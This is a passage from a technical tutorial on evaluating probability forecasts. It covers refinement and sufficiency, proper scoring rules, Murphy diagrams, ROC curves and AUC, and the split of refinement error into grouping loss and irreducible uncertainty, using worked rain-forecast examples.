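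If A is sufficient for B, A's resolution is at least as high as B's under every strictly proper loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* shows that the difference is the average divergence between B's calibrated probabilities and A's. X and the imitation of R differ only on the 20% of days when X forecasts 80% or 20% and the imitation forecasts 50%. The Brier divergence on those days is 0.09, so X's resolution is higher by 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 (0.090 compared with 0.072). For log loss, the divergence on those days is 0.278 bits, so X's resolution is higher by 0.2 × 0.278, or about 0.056 bits.

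The more refined forecaster can still have the higher total loss. Under log loss, for example, the forecaster who says 99%, 50% and 1% does worse than the one who says 50% every day.

### Being more refined does not mean knowing everything the other knows

Whether one forecaster is more refined than another depends on their separate records, not on how their forecasts relate on a given day. A more refined forecaster may therefore lack information that the less refined one has.

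Suppose that A forecasts a 90% or 10% chance of rain and B forecasts 80% or 20%, that each uses its two forecasts equally often, and that both are calibrated. A can imitate B by switching to the opposite forecast one time in eight, so A is more refined, and you would choose A if you could hear only one of them. But B can still add information to A's forecast. If their mistakes are independent given the weather, then after A has said 90%, hearing 80% from B raises the probability of rain to 97%, and hearing 20% lowers it to 69%.

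DeGroot gives an extreme example in which two experts each say only 25% or 75%. Both say 25% on 1/16 of occasions and both say 75% on 9/16, and the event always happens when they agree. They disagree on the remaining 6/16, and then the event never happens. Each expert is calibrated, and neither is more refined than the other, because one says 75% as often as the other does. Yet someone who hears both forecasts can predict every outcome with certainty.

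This distinction has caused some trouble in the literature. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* calls A sufficient for B if, on the days when B gives a particular forecast, A's calibrated probabilities average to B's. This is a condition on the two forecasters' joint behavior. In the example with independent mistakes, A's forecasts average only 69% on the days when B forecasts 80%, so the condition fails even though A can imitate B. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, makes the same point with two normally distributed signals that are independent given the outcome. One signal leads to better decisions than the other however the two kinds of error are weighted, but the joint condition fails. A weaker version does hold, in which some pair of imaginary forecasters with the same two sets of frequencies satisfies the condition.

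The joint condition does hold if one forecaster has all of the other's data and more, and both give the correct probability for the data they have. Tasche gives the example of two weather forecasters who receive readings from the same observation stations, one of whom also receives readings from additional stations.

### Tests that don't require finding the imitation

Looking for a suitable randomisation can be tedious, but there are equivalent tests that need only the frequencies of the calibrated forecasts.

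We can also reverse the imitation by starting from B's forecasts. A is at least as refined as B exactly when we can obtain A's frequencies by splitting B's forecasts into different values while keeping the average of each split equal to the original forecast. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. For example, we can get X's frequencies from R's by changing half of the 50% forecasts to 80% and the other half to 20%, which keeps their average at 50%.

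Another test compares forecasters' average shortfall, which is the average amount by which their forecasts fall below a threshold t, counting forecasts above t as zero. A is at least as refined as B if A's average shortfall is at least as large as B's at every threshold. This is second-order stochastic dominance, usually defined in textbooks by comparing areas under cumulative distribution curves. DeGroot and Fienberg show that it is enough to check thresholds equal to the probabilities that the forecasters can use. At 50%, X has an average shortfall of 0.15 and R has one of 0.12. Both have zero at 20% and 0.30 at 80%, so X is at least as refined as R.

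A theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya links refinement to entropy. It implies that A is at least as refined as B exactly when every convex function, meaning one whose graph bends upwards, has at least as high an average over A's forecasts as over B's. The entropy of a proper loss bends downwards, so minus the entropy is convex. If A is at least as refined as B, A's refinement error is therefore no higher than B's under every proper loss. Conversely, if A's refinement error is no higher under every proper loss, A is at least as refined as B, since Foster and Hart note that any curve that bends downwards is the entropy of some proper loss. When A is at least as refined as B, A's refinement error is strictly lower under a strictly proper loss, unless the two forecasters use every value equally often.

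DeGroot also expresses this comparison with the Lorenz curve, which economists use to measure income inequality. A more refined forecaster distributes probability more unequally among the days. The half of days with the lowest forecasts accounts for 20% of the sum of X's forecast probabilities, 26% of R's, and 50% of a constant forecaster's.

Two shortcuts can sometimes show that A is at least as refined as B. The first applies if A uses each value strictly between 0% and 100% no more often than B does. The second, found by the statisticians Stephen Vardeman and Glen Meeden, uses only the wet days. It applies if A's forecasts on those days tend to be higher than B's, meaning that they exceed any given value at least as often. A forecaster can fail this second test and still be more refined, as X is than R. X says 20% on a fifth of wet days, while R says 20% on 16% of them.

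### When two losses disagree

Most pairs of forecasters are harder to compare than X and R. Let Y be a forecaster who says 0% on 15% of days, 100% on another 15%, and 50% on the remaining 70%. Y is calibrated, and the base rate is again 50%.

Neither X nor Y can imitate the other. X is never certain, and randomizing cannot turn its forecasts of 80% and 20% into forecasts of 100% that are always right. Y forecasts 50% on 70% of days, which is too many to produce X's forecasts. The shortfall test confirms this, because Y has the larger average shortfall at a threshold of 20% (0.03 against 0), while X has the larger one at 50% (0.15 against 0.075).

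| | Refinement error, Brier | Refinement error, log loss (bits) | Uncertainty removed, Brier | Uncertainty removed, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 20% or 80% | 0.160 | 0.722 | 36% | 28% |
| Y: 0%, 50% or 100% | 0.175 | 0.700 | 30% | 30% |

X is better on the Brier score and Y is better on log loss. The last two columns show why. Y removes all the uncertainty on 30% of days and none on the others, so it removes 30% of the uncertainty under both losses. X moves from the base rate of 50% to either 80% or 20% every day, which removes 36% of the uncertainty under the Brier score but only 28% under log loss.

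Increasing the share of days on which Y is certain shows how large the zone of disagreement is. Y overtakes X on log loss when that share passes 28%, and on the Brier score when it passes 36%, but Y becomes more refined than X only when the share reaches 60%. Y can then imitate X by saying 80% instead of 100%, 20% instead of 0%, and tossing a coin to choose between 80% and 20% on days when it would have said 50%.

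Foster and Hart found that two other losses can rank the same pair of forecasters differently. Their example has ten days, five of them wet. One forecaster, X, says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. The other, a version of Y who is certain on 40% of days, says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are calibrated, so their whole loss is refinement error. Y has the lower quadratic loss (twice the Brier score used here), at 0.30 against 0.32 for X. X has the lower spherical loss, at 0.1754 against 0.1757 for Y.

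The spherical loss is the negative of the probability given to what happened, divided by √(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is the forecast. Its entropy, after subtracting the loss of a forecaster who is certain and right, is 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability of the event. Moving p from 50% to 80% removes 40.1% of the uncertainty on this measure, slightly more than 40%.

The margin is tiny because Foster and Hart needed only to show that a reversal is possible. They also consider a family of losses that includes the spherical loss. At one extreme of this family, refinement error is the error rate of someone who always bets on the likelier outcome, and the gap is large. The error is 0.20 for X and 0.30 for the bolder forecaster. Someone relying on the bolder forecaster has to guess on six days in ten and is wrong on half of those.

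Calibration error doesn't vary as much with the choice of loss. Foster and Hart prove that under any bounded proper loss, calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the quadratic calibration error. A forecaster whose quadratic calibration error is close to zero is therefore well calibrated under every bounded proper loss. The result doesn't cover log loss, which is unbounded. No similar bound holds when we compare two forecasters' refinement.

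Refinement is therefore only a partial order, which DeGroot describes as the drawback of so strong a comparison. DeGroot and Fienberg use strictly proper losses to compare the forecasters it leaves unranked. Any such loss gives every calibrated forecaster a refinement error. These errors always agree with the partial order where it applies, but the ranking of other pairs depends on the loss.

DeGroot and Fienberg consider someone who chooses at random each day whether to repeat A's forecast or B's. If A and B are calibrated, the mixture is too, but it is at least as refined as A only if B is. Averaging the two forecasts instead can make them uncalibrated. For example, averaging a perfect forecaster's probabilities with those of someone who always says 50% gives 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, so it rains every time the forecast is 75% and never when it is 25%.

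### Losses as collections of decisions

To choose between X and Y, we need to know what the forecasts are for. Foster and Hart point out that every decision problem gives rise to a proper loss and every proper loss comes from some decision problem, so choosing an entropy amounts to deciding which decisions matter.

The simplest decisions have two options, like the farmer's choice between protecting a crop and leaving it exposed. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above t, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If the farmer protects the crop on a dry day, he loses t more than someone who knew the weather in advance, and if he leaves it exposed on a wet day, he loses 1 − t more, with both amounts measured as shares of the preventable loss.

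Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that a single method of comparing forecasters includes every proper loss and every simple two-option decision as special cases. For yes-or-no events, a proper loss is a weighted mixture of the losses of farmers with different thresholds. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. To see this, suppose the forecast is x and it rains. Farmers with a threshold t above x left their crops exposed, and each wasted 1 − t. Over all thresholds from x to 1, this adds up to (1 − x)²/2. If it stays dry, farmers with t below x wasted t each, which adds up to x²/2. Doubling both results gives the Brier score.

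Other losses weight the thresholds differently. The weight at threshold t is minus the second derivative of the entropy at t, which measures how sharply the entropy curve bends. It is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss in natural units. Log loss therefore gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, while the spherical loss gives the 1% threshold about a third of the weight it gives the 50% threshold.

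This explains why the rankings of X and Y change. The table shows the average waste for farmers who know the forecaster's record and act on it.

| Threshold t | Base rate every day | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 30% | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.175 |

The figures for 70%, 80% and 90% are the same as those for 30%, 20% and 10%. X is better for thresholds between about 29% and 71%, and Y is better for all others. Farmers with thresholds of 20% or less gain nothing from X, because they would protect their crops even after X's lower forecast.

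The two farmers from the earlier example, who would each lose £100 if rain reached an unprotected crop, therefore prefer different forecasters. The farmer who pays £30 for protection has an average daily cost of £25.00 with X and £25.50 with Y. The farmer who pays £15 has an average daily cost of £15.00 with X and £12.75 with Y. Both are right, so no general measure of refinement could rank X and Y correctly for both farmers.

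A graph of these figures against the threshold is a Murphy diagram. Jordan (2016) explains in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation* that it was named after Allan Murphy and shows all the elementary losses at once. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. If the curves cross, readers can compare the forecasters at the thresholds that matter to them. Tasche calls the same graph a Brier curve, and the area under it is half the Brier score. For forecasts as issued, the curve includes the effects of calibration error. After relabelling, differences between the curves reflect only refinement, and comparing them at every threshold is the same as the shortfall test. For calibrated forecasts, the waste at t is t(1 − b) minus the average shortfall below t, where b is the base rate.

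When the curves cross, someone who has both forecasts can also combine them into a better one. Tasche describes a method, based on work by John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny, in which one follows the better forecaster at each threshold. The new forecast is the share of thresholds at which one would protect the crop. For example, when X says 80% and Y says 50%, the new forecast is 71%. No matter how the two forecasters' mistakes coincide, the combined forecasts have a Brier score of at most 0.143, compared with 0.160 for X and 0.175 for Y.

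This approach works neatly only for events with two outcomes. With more outcomes there are far more kinds of elementary loss, and Jordan cites results from convex analysis which suggest that it may not be possible to list them all.

### The case for log loss

If we know the decision, we should use its loss. Often we don't know it, because a forecast has many users or because we want to judge the forecaster's knowledge in general. The usual arguments for log loss in that situation come from betting and coding.

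John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the betting argument in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on rain every day, and a gambler divides all their money between rain and no rain in proportion to the calibrated probabilities. After a forecast of 80% from X, the money is multiplied by 1.6 if it rains and by 0.4 if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.278 doublings a day, which is X's resolution in bits. With Y, the money doubles on 30% of days and stays the same on the others, for an average of 0.300 doublings a day. After 100 typical days, a gambler following Y has about 1.1 billion times the starting sum, and one following X has about 235 million times.

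The result depends on the gambler reinvesting everything. Someone who bets £1 a day on the more likely outcome, at the same even odds, wins an average of 60p a day with X and 30p with Y. This gambler's decision has a threshold of 50%, where X is better. The betting argument therefore supports log loss for people whose gains and losses compound, but not for everyone who bets.

In coding, refinement error under log loss is the average length of the shortest message that gives a record of the outcomes to someone who already has the forecasts. For 1,000 days' weather, the message needs 700 bits with Y's forecasts, because the 300 certain days need none and the other 700 need one bit each. With X's forecasts, it needs an average of about 722 bits, even with the best code. This interpretation doesn't depend on anyone's costs, which is a good reason to use refinement error under log loss as a measure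 of information. But a forecaster with more information in this sense isn't necessarily more useful for a given decision.

Log loss also gives far more weight than the Brier score to decisions about rare events. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% have less than 1% of the total weight under the Brier score, but under log loss they have as much weight as those between 10% and 53%. If people would take precautions against a flood even when its probability is 0.5%, log loss reflects their interests better.

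The drawback is that a few surprising days can change the ranking. Suppose that over 1,000 days Y forecast 0% on 150 days and 100% on another 150, and was wrong on 2 days in each group. Those four days would raise Y's refinement error from 0.175 to 0.179 on the Brier score, which hardly matters. On log loss they would raise it from 0.700 to 0.731 bits, which would put X ahead on both losses.

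## Refinement and the power to tell outcomes apart

To calculate refinement error, we group the days by forecast and count how often it rained in each group. We can also group the same days by outcome and compare the forecasts that came before wet days with those that came before dry days. Discrimination is how much these two sets of forecasts differ.

### Two ways to read the same record

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, set out both readings. If f is the forecast and y is the outcome, we can write the share of days with each combination in two ways:

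P(f, y) = P(f) × P(y|f)

P(f, y) = P(y) × P(f|y)

The calibration–refinement factorisation combines how often the forecaster uses each value with how often it rains after that value. The likelihood–base rate factorisation combines the base rate with how often the forecaster uses each value on wet days and on dry days. In the running example, it rained on 500 of the 1,000 days, and the second factorisation is shown below.

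| Forecast | Share of wet days | Share of dry days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 16% | 64% |

Neither reading loses anything. With three forecast values and two outcomes, five numbers describe the whole record, and either factorisation supplies all five.

Refinement can be confused with refinement error. Murphy and Winkler use "refinement" for P(f), the distribution of the announced forecasts, and Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, accordingly lists it as another name for sharpness. Refinement error also depends on how often it rained after each forecast.

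To measure discrimination, we need the forecasts for both outcomes. Someone who forecasts a 100% chance of rain every day has a perfect record on wet days but doesn't distinguish them from dry ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on dramatic events can be badly misleading. They simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the good forecaster. But on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Newspapers make a similar comparison when they celebrate economists who predicted a crash.

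### Resolution from the other side

Meteorologists usually derive resolution from the first factorisation and discrimination from the second, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) does. Under log loss, however, both factorisations give the same value for resolution.

Take the wet days that had a forecast of 90%. It rained on 80% of all the days with this forecast, and the base rate is 50%, so the forecast should multiply a listener's probability of rain by 1.6. From the other side, the forecaster said 90% on 64% of wet days but on only 40% of all days, and 64/40 is also 1.6. Bayes' theorem guarantees the match:

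P(y|f) / P(y) = P(f|y) / P(f).

Resolution under log loss is the average of the base-2 logarithm of this ratio over all days. If we average within each forecast first, we get the average divergence between the base rate and C, which is how we defined resolution. If we average within each outcome first, we get

resolution = b × D(wet) + (1 − b) × D(dry),

where b is the base rate and D(wet) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts on wet days and the forecasts on all days. Information theorists call this weighted sum the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the wet-day and dry-day forecasts. In the running example,

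D(wet) = 0.64 log₂ 1.6 + 0.20 log₂ 1 + 0.16 log₂ 0.4 = 0.222 bits.

D(dry) is the same by symmetry, so resolution is 0.222 bits, as before.

Masnadi-Shirazi derives this identity and connects it to maximum marginal diversity, a machine learning method. With this method, a designer choosing one measurement, such as air pressure or humidity, for a classifier picks the one whose distribution differs most between the classes. That measurement also has the lowest refinement error under log loss.

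The Brier score has a similar formula. Its resolution is

b²(1 − b)² × sum over f of (P(f|wet) − P(f|dry))² / P(f),

which is 0.072 in the running example. Under any proper loss, the two sets of forecasts and the base rate are enough to calculate resolution.

The log-loss formula shows why the same forecasting habits give less resolution where rain is rare. The forecaster who says "rain" before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones has a resolution of 0.278 bits at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 10%, D(wet) is 0.92 bits but D(dry) is only 0.014, because the forecasts on dry days look much like the forecasts on all days. Wet days get only a tenth of the weight, so resolution falls to 0.105 bits.

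### The ROC curve

To picture discrimination without the base rate, we can turn the forecasts into yes-or-no calls. Choose a threshold and call "rain" whenever the forecast reaches it. The hit rate is the share of wet days with a call of rain, and the false alarm rate is the share of dry days with one. (Meteorologists also use a "false alarm ratio", which is the share of rain calls that turn out wrong.)

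In the running example, a threshold of 90% gives a hit rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Lowering the threshold to 50% raises them to 84% and 36%, and lowering it to 10% raises both to 100%. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and joins the points with straight lines. It starts at (0, 0), which represents never calling rain. A forecaster with no discrimination has a curve along the diagonal, while a perfect forecaster's curve passes through the top left corner. The method comes from signal detection theory. According to Glahn (2004), Ian Mason brought it into meteorology in the early 1980s, building on work by John Swets.

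The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting a tie as half. In the running example, the wet day has the higher forecast with probability 0.666 and there is a tie with probability 0.245, so AUC is 0.666 + 0.122 = 0.788. AUC would be the same if the forecasts were 99%, 50% and 1%, because only their order matters.

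The calibrated probabilities can be calculated from the slopes of the curve and the base rate. Each segment's slope is the share of wet days that had a particular forecast divided by the share of dry days that had it. For the 90% forecast this is 64/16 = 4. Multiplying by the odds of the base rate, here 1 to 1, gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a C of 80%. The curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, exactly when C never falls as the forecast rises.

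### Higher curves and more refined forecasters

One forecaster is sufficient for another exactly when the first forecaster's best achievable ROC curve is never below the second's. To get a forecaster's best achievable curve, we order the forecasts by C before applying the thresholds. We can then reach any point on a straight segment of the curve by randomising between the thresholds at its two ends.

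To see why the rule holds, go back to the farmers who protect their crops when the chance of rain is above t. A farmer wastes t on each false alarm and 1 − t on each miss, so the average waste is

t(1 − b) × false alarm rate + (1 − t)b × (1 − hit rate).

Suppose A's curve is nowhere lower than B's. For any point a farmer uses on B's curve, A offers the same false alarm rate and at least as high a hit rate, so no farmer does worse by switching to A. Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of the farmers' losses, so A's refinement error is no higher than B's under any proper loss, and A is sufficient for B.

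Now suppose B's curve rises above A's somewhere. Since A's curve is concave, we can draw a straight line with all of A's curve below it and a point of B's curve above it. The line's slope corresponds to some threshold t, and a farmer with that threshold does better with B.

This argument works for any base rate strictly between 0 and 1. If A is sufficient for B in one climate, it is sufficient in any other, provided that neither forecaster changes how often they give each forecast on wet days or how often they give it on dry days.

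The curves of X and R illustrate the rule. X, who says 80% or 20%, has a curve with a single corner, at a false alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 80%. R has the same curve as the overconfident forecaster in the running example, with corners at (16%, 64%) and (36%, 84%). Both corners lie on X's curve, but between them R's curve is a straight line that passes below X's corner. This straight section comes from the days on which R says 50% and X doesn't.

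Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as many times as their Murphy diagrams do. X and Y are both calibrated, and refinement does not rank them. Y is certain on 30% of days and says 50% on the rest. Y's ROC curve starts at a hit rate of 30% with no false alarms and reaches a hit rate of 100% at a false alarm rate of 70%. It is above X's for false alarm rates below 10% and between 60% and 100%, and below X's in between. The curves therefore cross twice, matching the two thresholds, about 29% and 71%, at which farmers switch between X and Y.

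### What AUC adds up

X has an AUC of 0.80 and Y has an AUC of 0.755, so X ranks higher by AUC, as it does by the Brier score, but Y ranks higher by log loss.

It is easier to see why if we rewrite AUC in terms of C. Draw two days at random and take the gap between their calibrated probabilities. When the forecasts are in the order of C,

AUC = ½ + (average gap) / (4b(1 − b)).

The average gap is 0.30 for X and 0.255 for Y. Resolution under the Brier score is half the average *squared* gap, so the two measures are closely related, but they can rank forecasters differently. If we increase the share of days on which Y is certain, Y overtakes X on the Brier score at 36% but not on AUC until just under 37%.

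A more refined forecaster never has a lower AUC, because their curve is never lower. But AUC isn't the resolution of any fixed proper loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues report an objection by the statistician David Hand, who showed that AUC can be written as a mixture of the farmers' losses in which the weights depend on the forecasts. Giving a threshold more weight for one forecaster than for another is hard to justify. They also cite an example by Simon Byrne in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected AUC than the true ones. A tournament that ranked entrants by AUC could therefore reward dishonest forecasts. Byrne found that the true probabilities do give the highest expected AUC if the entrants know in advance how many events will happen.

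### When the forecasts are in the wrong order

A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain before every wet day and a 100% chance before every dry one has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, an infinite log loss, and an AUC of 0. All of the loss is calibration error. Refinement error is zero because anyone who knows the record can predict the weather perfectly by reversing the forecasts.

An AUC of 0 also indicates perfect separation. Reversing the order of the forecasts changes the AUC to 1 minus its original value, which improves any AUC below ½. In the running example, swapping the 90% and 10% forecasts would give the forecaster an AUC of 0.212, and reversing the order would then raise it to 0.788.

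Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose someone forecasts a 50% chance of rain before every wet day, and before dry days forecasts 0% half the time and 100% the other half. A random wet day has a higher forecast than a random dry day exactly half the time, so AUC is 0.5, the same as for someone who knows nothing. But refinement error is again zero, because rain always follows a forecast of 50% and never follows one of 0% or 100%.

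Unlike refinement error, AUC can change when a one-to-one relabelling alters the order of the forecasts. An AUC of ½ is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a resolution of zero. If we order the forecasts by C before drawing the curve, this difference disappears, and both of these forecasters get an AUC of 1.

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead correct the curve by isotonic regression, which estimates C on the assumption that it never falls as the forecast rises. This merges neighbouring forecasts that are out of order but never reverses them, so the forecaster who is always wrong would get an AUC of ½ and a resolution of zero. They argue that we can assess potential ability only if higher forecasts are supposed to mean higher probabilities. This is usually sensible for real forecasters, since a reversal in a short record is more likely to be chance than real information reported backwards.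 But if a forecaster really does have the sign wrong, the method hides everything they know.

### The lowest rate of wrong calls

Many people want only a yes-or-no forecast. If they know the record, they will be wrong least often by predicting rain when C is above 50% and no rain when it is below. The share of days they get wrong is then the smaller of C and 1 − C. In the running example, they are wrong on 20% of 800 days and 50% of the other 200, or 26% of all days.

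Refinement error under the Brier score sets limits on this rate. Let m be the smaller of C and 1 − C. Since m is at most ½,

m(1 − m) ≤ m ≤ 2m(1 − m).

Averaging this over the days puts the lowest error rate between the Brier refinement error and twice that error. In the running example, these limits are 0.178 and 0.356.

The upper limit is the error rate of a listener who predicts the weather by copying it from a randomly chosen earlier day with the same forecast. The weather on the two days differs with probability 2C(1 − C), and the best method can't be wrong more often than this crude one. Masnadi-Shirazi notes that this limit is also the long-run error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar case it has seen.

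Masnadi-Shirazi shows that refinement errors under other losses give upper limits too, once we scale each entropy to equal ½ at C = 50%. For log loss this means halving the number of bits.

| | Running example | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier refinement error | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Lowest error rate | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| Twice the Brier refinement error | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.350 |
| Half the log-loss refinement error | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.350 |
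| AUC | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.755 |

X and Y have similar refinement errors on the Brier score, but Y's lowest error rate is much higher than X's. All of Y's remaining uncertainty is on days with a C of 50%, where the error rate reaches its limit of 2m(1 − m). X's uncertainty is spread evenly over all days, which gives the lowest error rate possible for that refinement error.

The limits are loose because the error rate is the refinement error of a loss that gives all its weight to a single decision threshold, 50%. Masnadi-Shirazi constructs a series of losses with weights proportional to (t(1 − t))ⁿ for even n, which concentrate around that threshold as n increases. In the running example, the upper limit falls from 0.356 for the Brier score (n = 0) to 0.326 for n = 2 and 0.311 for n = 4, and it approaches 0.26 as n grows.

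A measure that depends on a single threshold can miss information. In a desert with rain on 1% of days, the forecaster with hit and false alarm rates of 80% and 20% never raises the chance of rain above 3.9%, so the best call is always "dry". The lowest error rate is therefore 1% with or without the forecasts. Yet AUC is 0.80, and the forecasts remove 15% of the uncertainty under log loss.

### Yates's covariance decomposition

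A simpler way to measure discrimination is to subtract the average forecast on dry days from the average forecast on wet days. In the running example these averages are 69.2% and 30.8%, a difference of 0.384. Yates built a decomposition of the Brier score around this comparison:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + variance of forecasts + (average forecast − b)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes.

The covariance is b(1 − b) times the difference between the two averages. In the running example the Brier score is 0.250 + 0.128 + 0 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.186.

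The formula doesn't require us to group the days, which is an advantage when a forecaster rarely repeats a number. Murphy's decomposition needs groups, so analysts usually round the forecasts first, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

But unlike resolution, the covariance depends on the announced numbers. If the forecaster switches to 99% and 1%, the covariance rises from 0.096 to 0.118, although resolution stays the same. The bolder forecasts also raise the variance term, which counts against the forecaster. If the forecaster announces C instead, the covariance falls to 0.072, which is the resolution. For any calibrated forecaster, the difference between the two averages equals the share of uncertainty removed on the Brier score, here 0.288.

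In a real example from Brown, two forecasters predicted aircraft icing conditions near several large US cities, in outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead and short-term forecasts 1 to 8 hours ahead. The difference between the averages was 0.14 for the outlooks and 0.29 for the short-term forecasts, which suggests that discrimination doubled. Resolution rose less, from 0.05 to 0.07, or from about 20% to 30% of the uncertainty. Part of the doubling probably came from bolder forecasts, since their standard deviation rose from 0.18 to 0.25.

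Yates also split the variance of the forecasts into two parts. One is the minimum needed to produce the observed difference between the averages. The other is the variation among forecasts on days with the same outcome. A forecaster with partial information has to give some wet days a lower probability than others, so Merkle and Hartman are too harsh on informed forecasters when they call this variation noise and treat lower values as better. The variation is zero for someone who says 50% every day and 0.058 for X, who is calibrated and knows far more. Merkle and Hartman acknowledge that the term is hard to compare across forecasters because it depends on the covariance.

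### Which measure to report

The choice depends on what people will do with the forecasts. If they will use the forecasts as they are, the total loss matters most. If they can recalibrate them first, they should compare refinement errors, using a loss that suits their decisions. The lowest error rate is enough when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad and nobody will use the forecasts for anything else.

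AUC suits tasks that use only the order of the forecasts, such as choosing which 50 of 1,000 buildings to inspect. It is also useful for comparing places with different base rates, since the forecaster with hit and false alarm rates of 80% and 20% has an AUC of 0.80 everywhere. But a user in the desert can't tell from the AUC that 96% of the calls of rain will be wrong. Mixing subjects also remains a problem, because with two subjects whose base rates are 90% and 10%, someone who knows only those rates gets an AUC of 0.90.

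Brown recommends looking at several diagrams together, because ROC curves ignore calibration and can make very unreliable forecasts look skilful. Dimitriadis and colleagues use one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares to show what a single number can hide. Their data cover 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of the chosen strength occurred on 30.3% of those days, so the uncertainty component of the Brier score was 0.211.

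| Source of forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The American forecasts were best on every measure. The Dublin forecasts had the worst Brier score, but their main fault was calibration, and after recalibration they would have been about as good as the Belgian ones and clearly better than the Korean ones. The Korean forecasts had an infinite average log loss because at least one gave zero probability to what happened. Their resolution under log loss was still about 0.12 bits, compared with 0.18 for Dublin.

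## What refinement error contains: lost information and irreducible uncertainty

The overconfident forecaster in the running example said 10% on 400 days, and it rained on 80 of them. Refinement error counts the uncertainty within that group, but we can't tell from it whether anyone could have done better. Given everything a forecaster could have known the evening before, the chance of rain may have been 20% on all 400 days, or it may have been 65% on 100 of them and 5% on the other 300, and the forecaster missed the difference. Either way we would expect 80 wet days, and the refinement error would be the same. To find out how much of it is the forecaster's fault, we need to look at the evidence behind the forecasts.

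### Adding the evidence

Let Q be the probability of rain given all the evidence available on a particular day. We assume that the forecaster knows nothing about the weather beyond this evidence. Over the days that share a forecast x, Q therefore averages to C, the calibrated probability for that forecast.

By the definition of divergence, someone who announces C when the probability is Q has an expected loss of

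L(C, Q) = d(C, Q) + e(Q).

Now average both sides over the days that share a forecast. C is the same on all of them, and L(C, Q) is a straight line in Q, so its average is its value at the average Q. That value is L(C, C), or e(C). Averaging over all the forecasts gives

refinement error = average of d(C, Q) + average of e(Q).

The average of d(C, Q) is the grouping loss, the part of refinement error that comes from giving the same forecast to days with different chances of rain. The average of e(Q) is the irreducible uncertainty, which remains for someone who makes perfect use of the evidence. Adding calibration error gives the whole loss:

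average loss = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible uncertainty.

For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average of (C − Q)², which is the variance of Q among days with the same forecast. If the 400 days were a mixture of 65% days and 5% days, grouping loss would account for 0.0675 of that group's refinement error of 0.16, but it would be zero if the chance were 20% every day.

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, proved this split for every strictly proper loss. They had introduced the term "grouping loss" a year earlier, and Tasche suggests "information gap loss" as another name. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the split from a more general rule about nested levels of information, each including everything in the one before. Each step to a richer level splits the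 remaining entropy into a divergence, which the new information removes, and a smaller entropy.

The levels form a chain. If we start from the base rate, the first step is to the forecast and the second is to the evidence, so

uncertainty = resolution + grouping loss + irreducible uncertainty.

For log loss, resolution is the information the forecast gives about the outcome. Grouping loss is the information about the outcome that is in the evidence but not in the forecast. Formally, it is the conditional mutual information between outcome and evidence given the forecast, which is the average number of bits a listener would gain about the outcome by seeing the evidence after hearing the forecast. Irreducible uncertainty is the conditional entropy of the outcome given the evidence.

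### Three forecasters with one barometer

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the split with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with a 10% chance. Suppose a barometer shows which kind of day it is, and a forecaster with access to it says 50% every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the Brier grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

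We can add two colleagues who use the same barometer. One misreads it at random one day in four and stays calibrated by saying 70% or 30%. The other always reads it correctly and says 90% or 10%.

| Forecasts | Refinement error, Brier | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Refinement error, log loss (bits) | Grouping loss (bits) | Irreducible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
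| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.881 | 0.412 | 0.469 |
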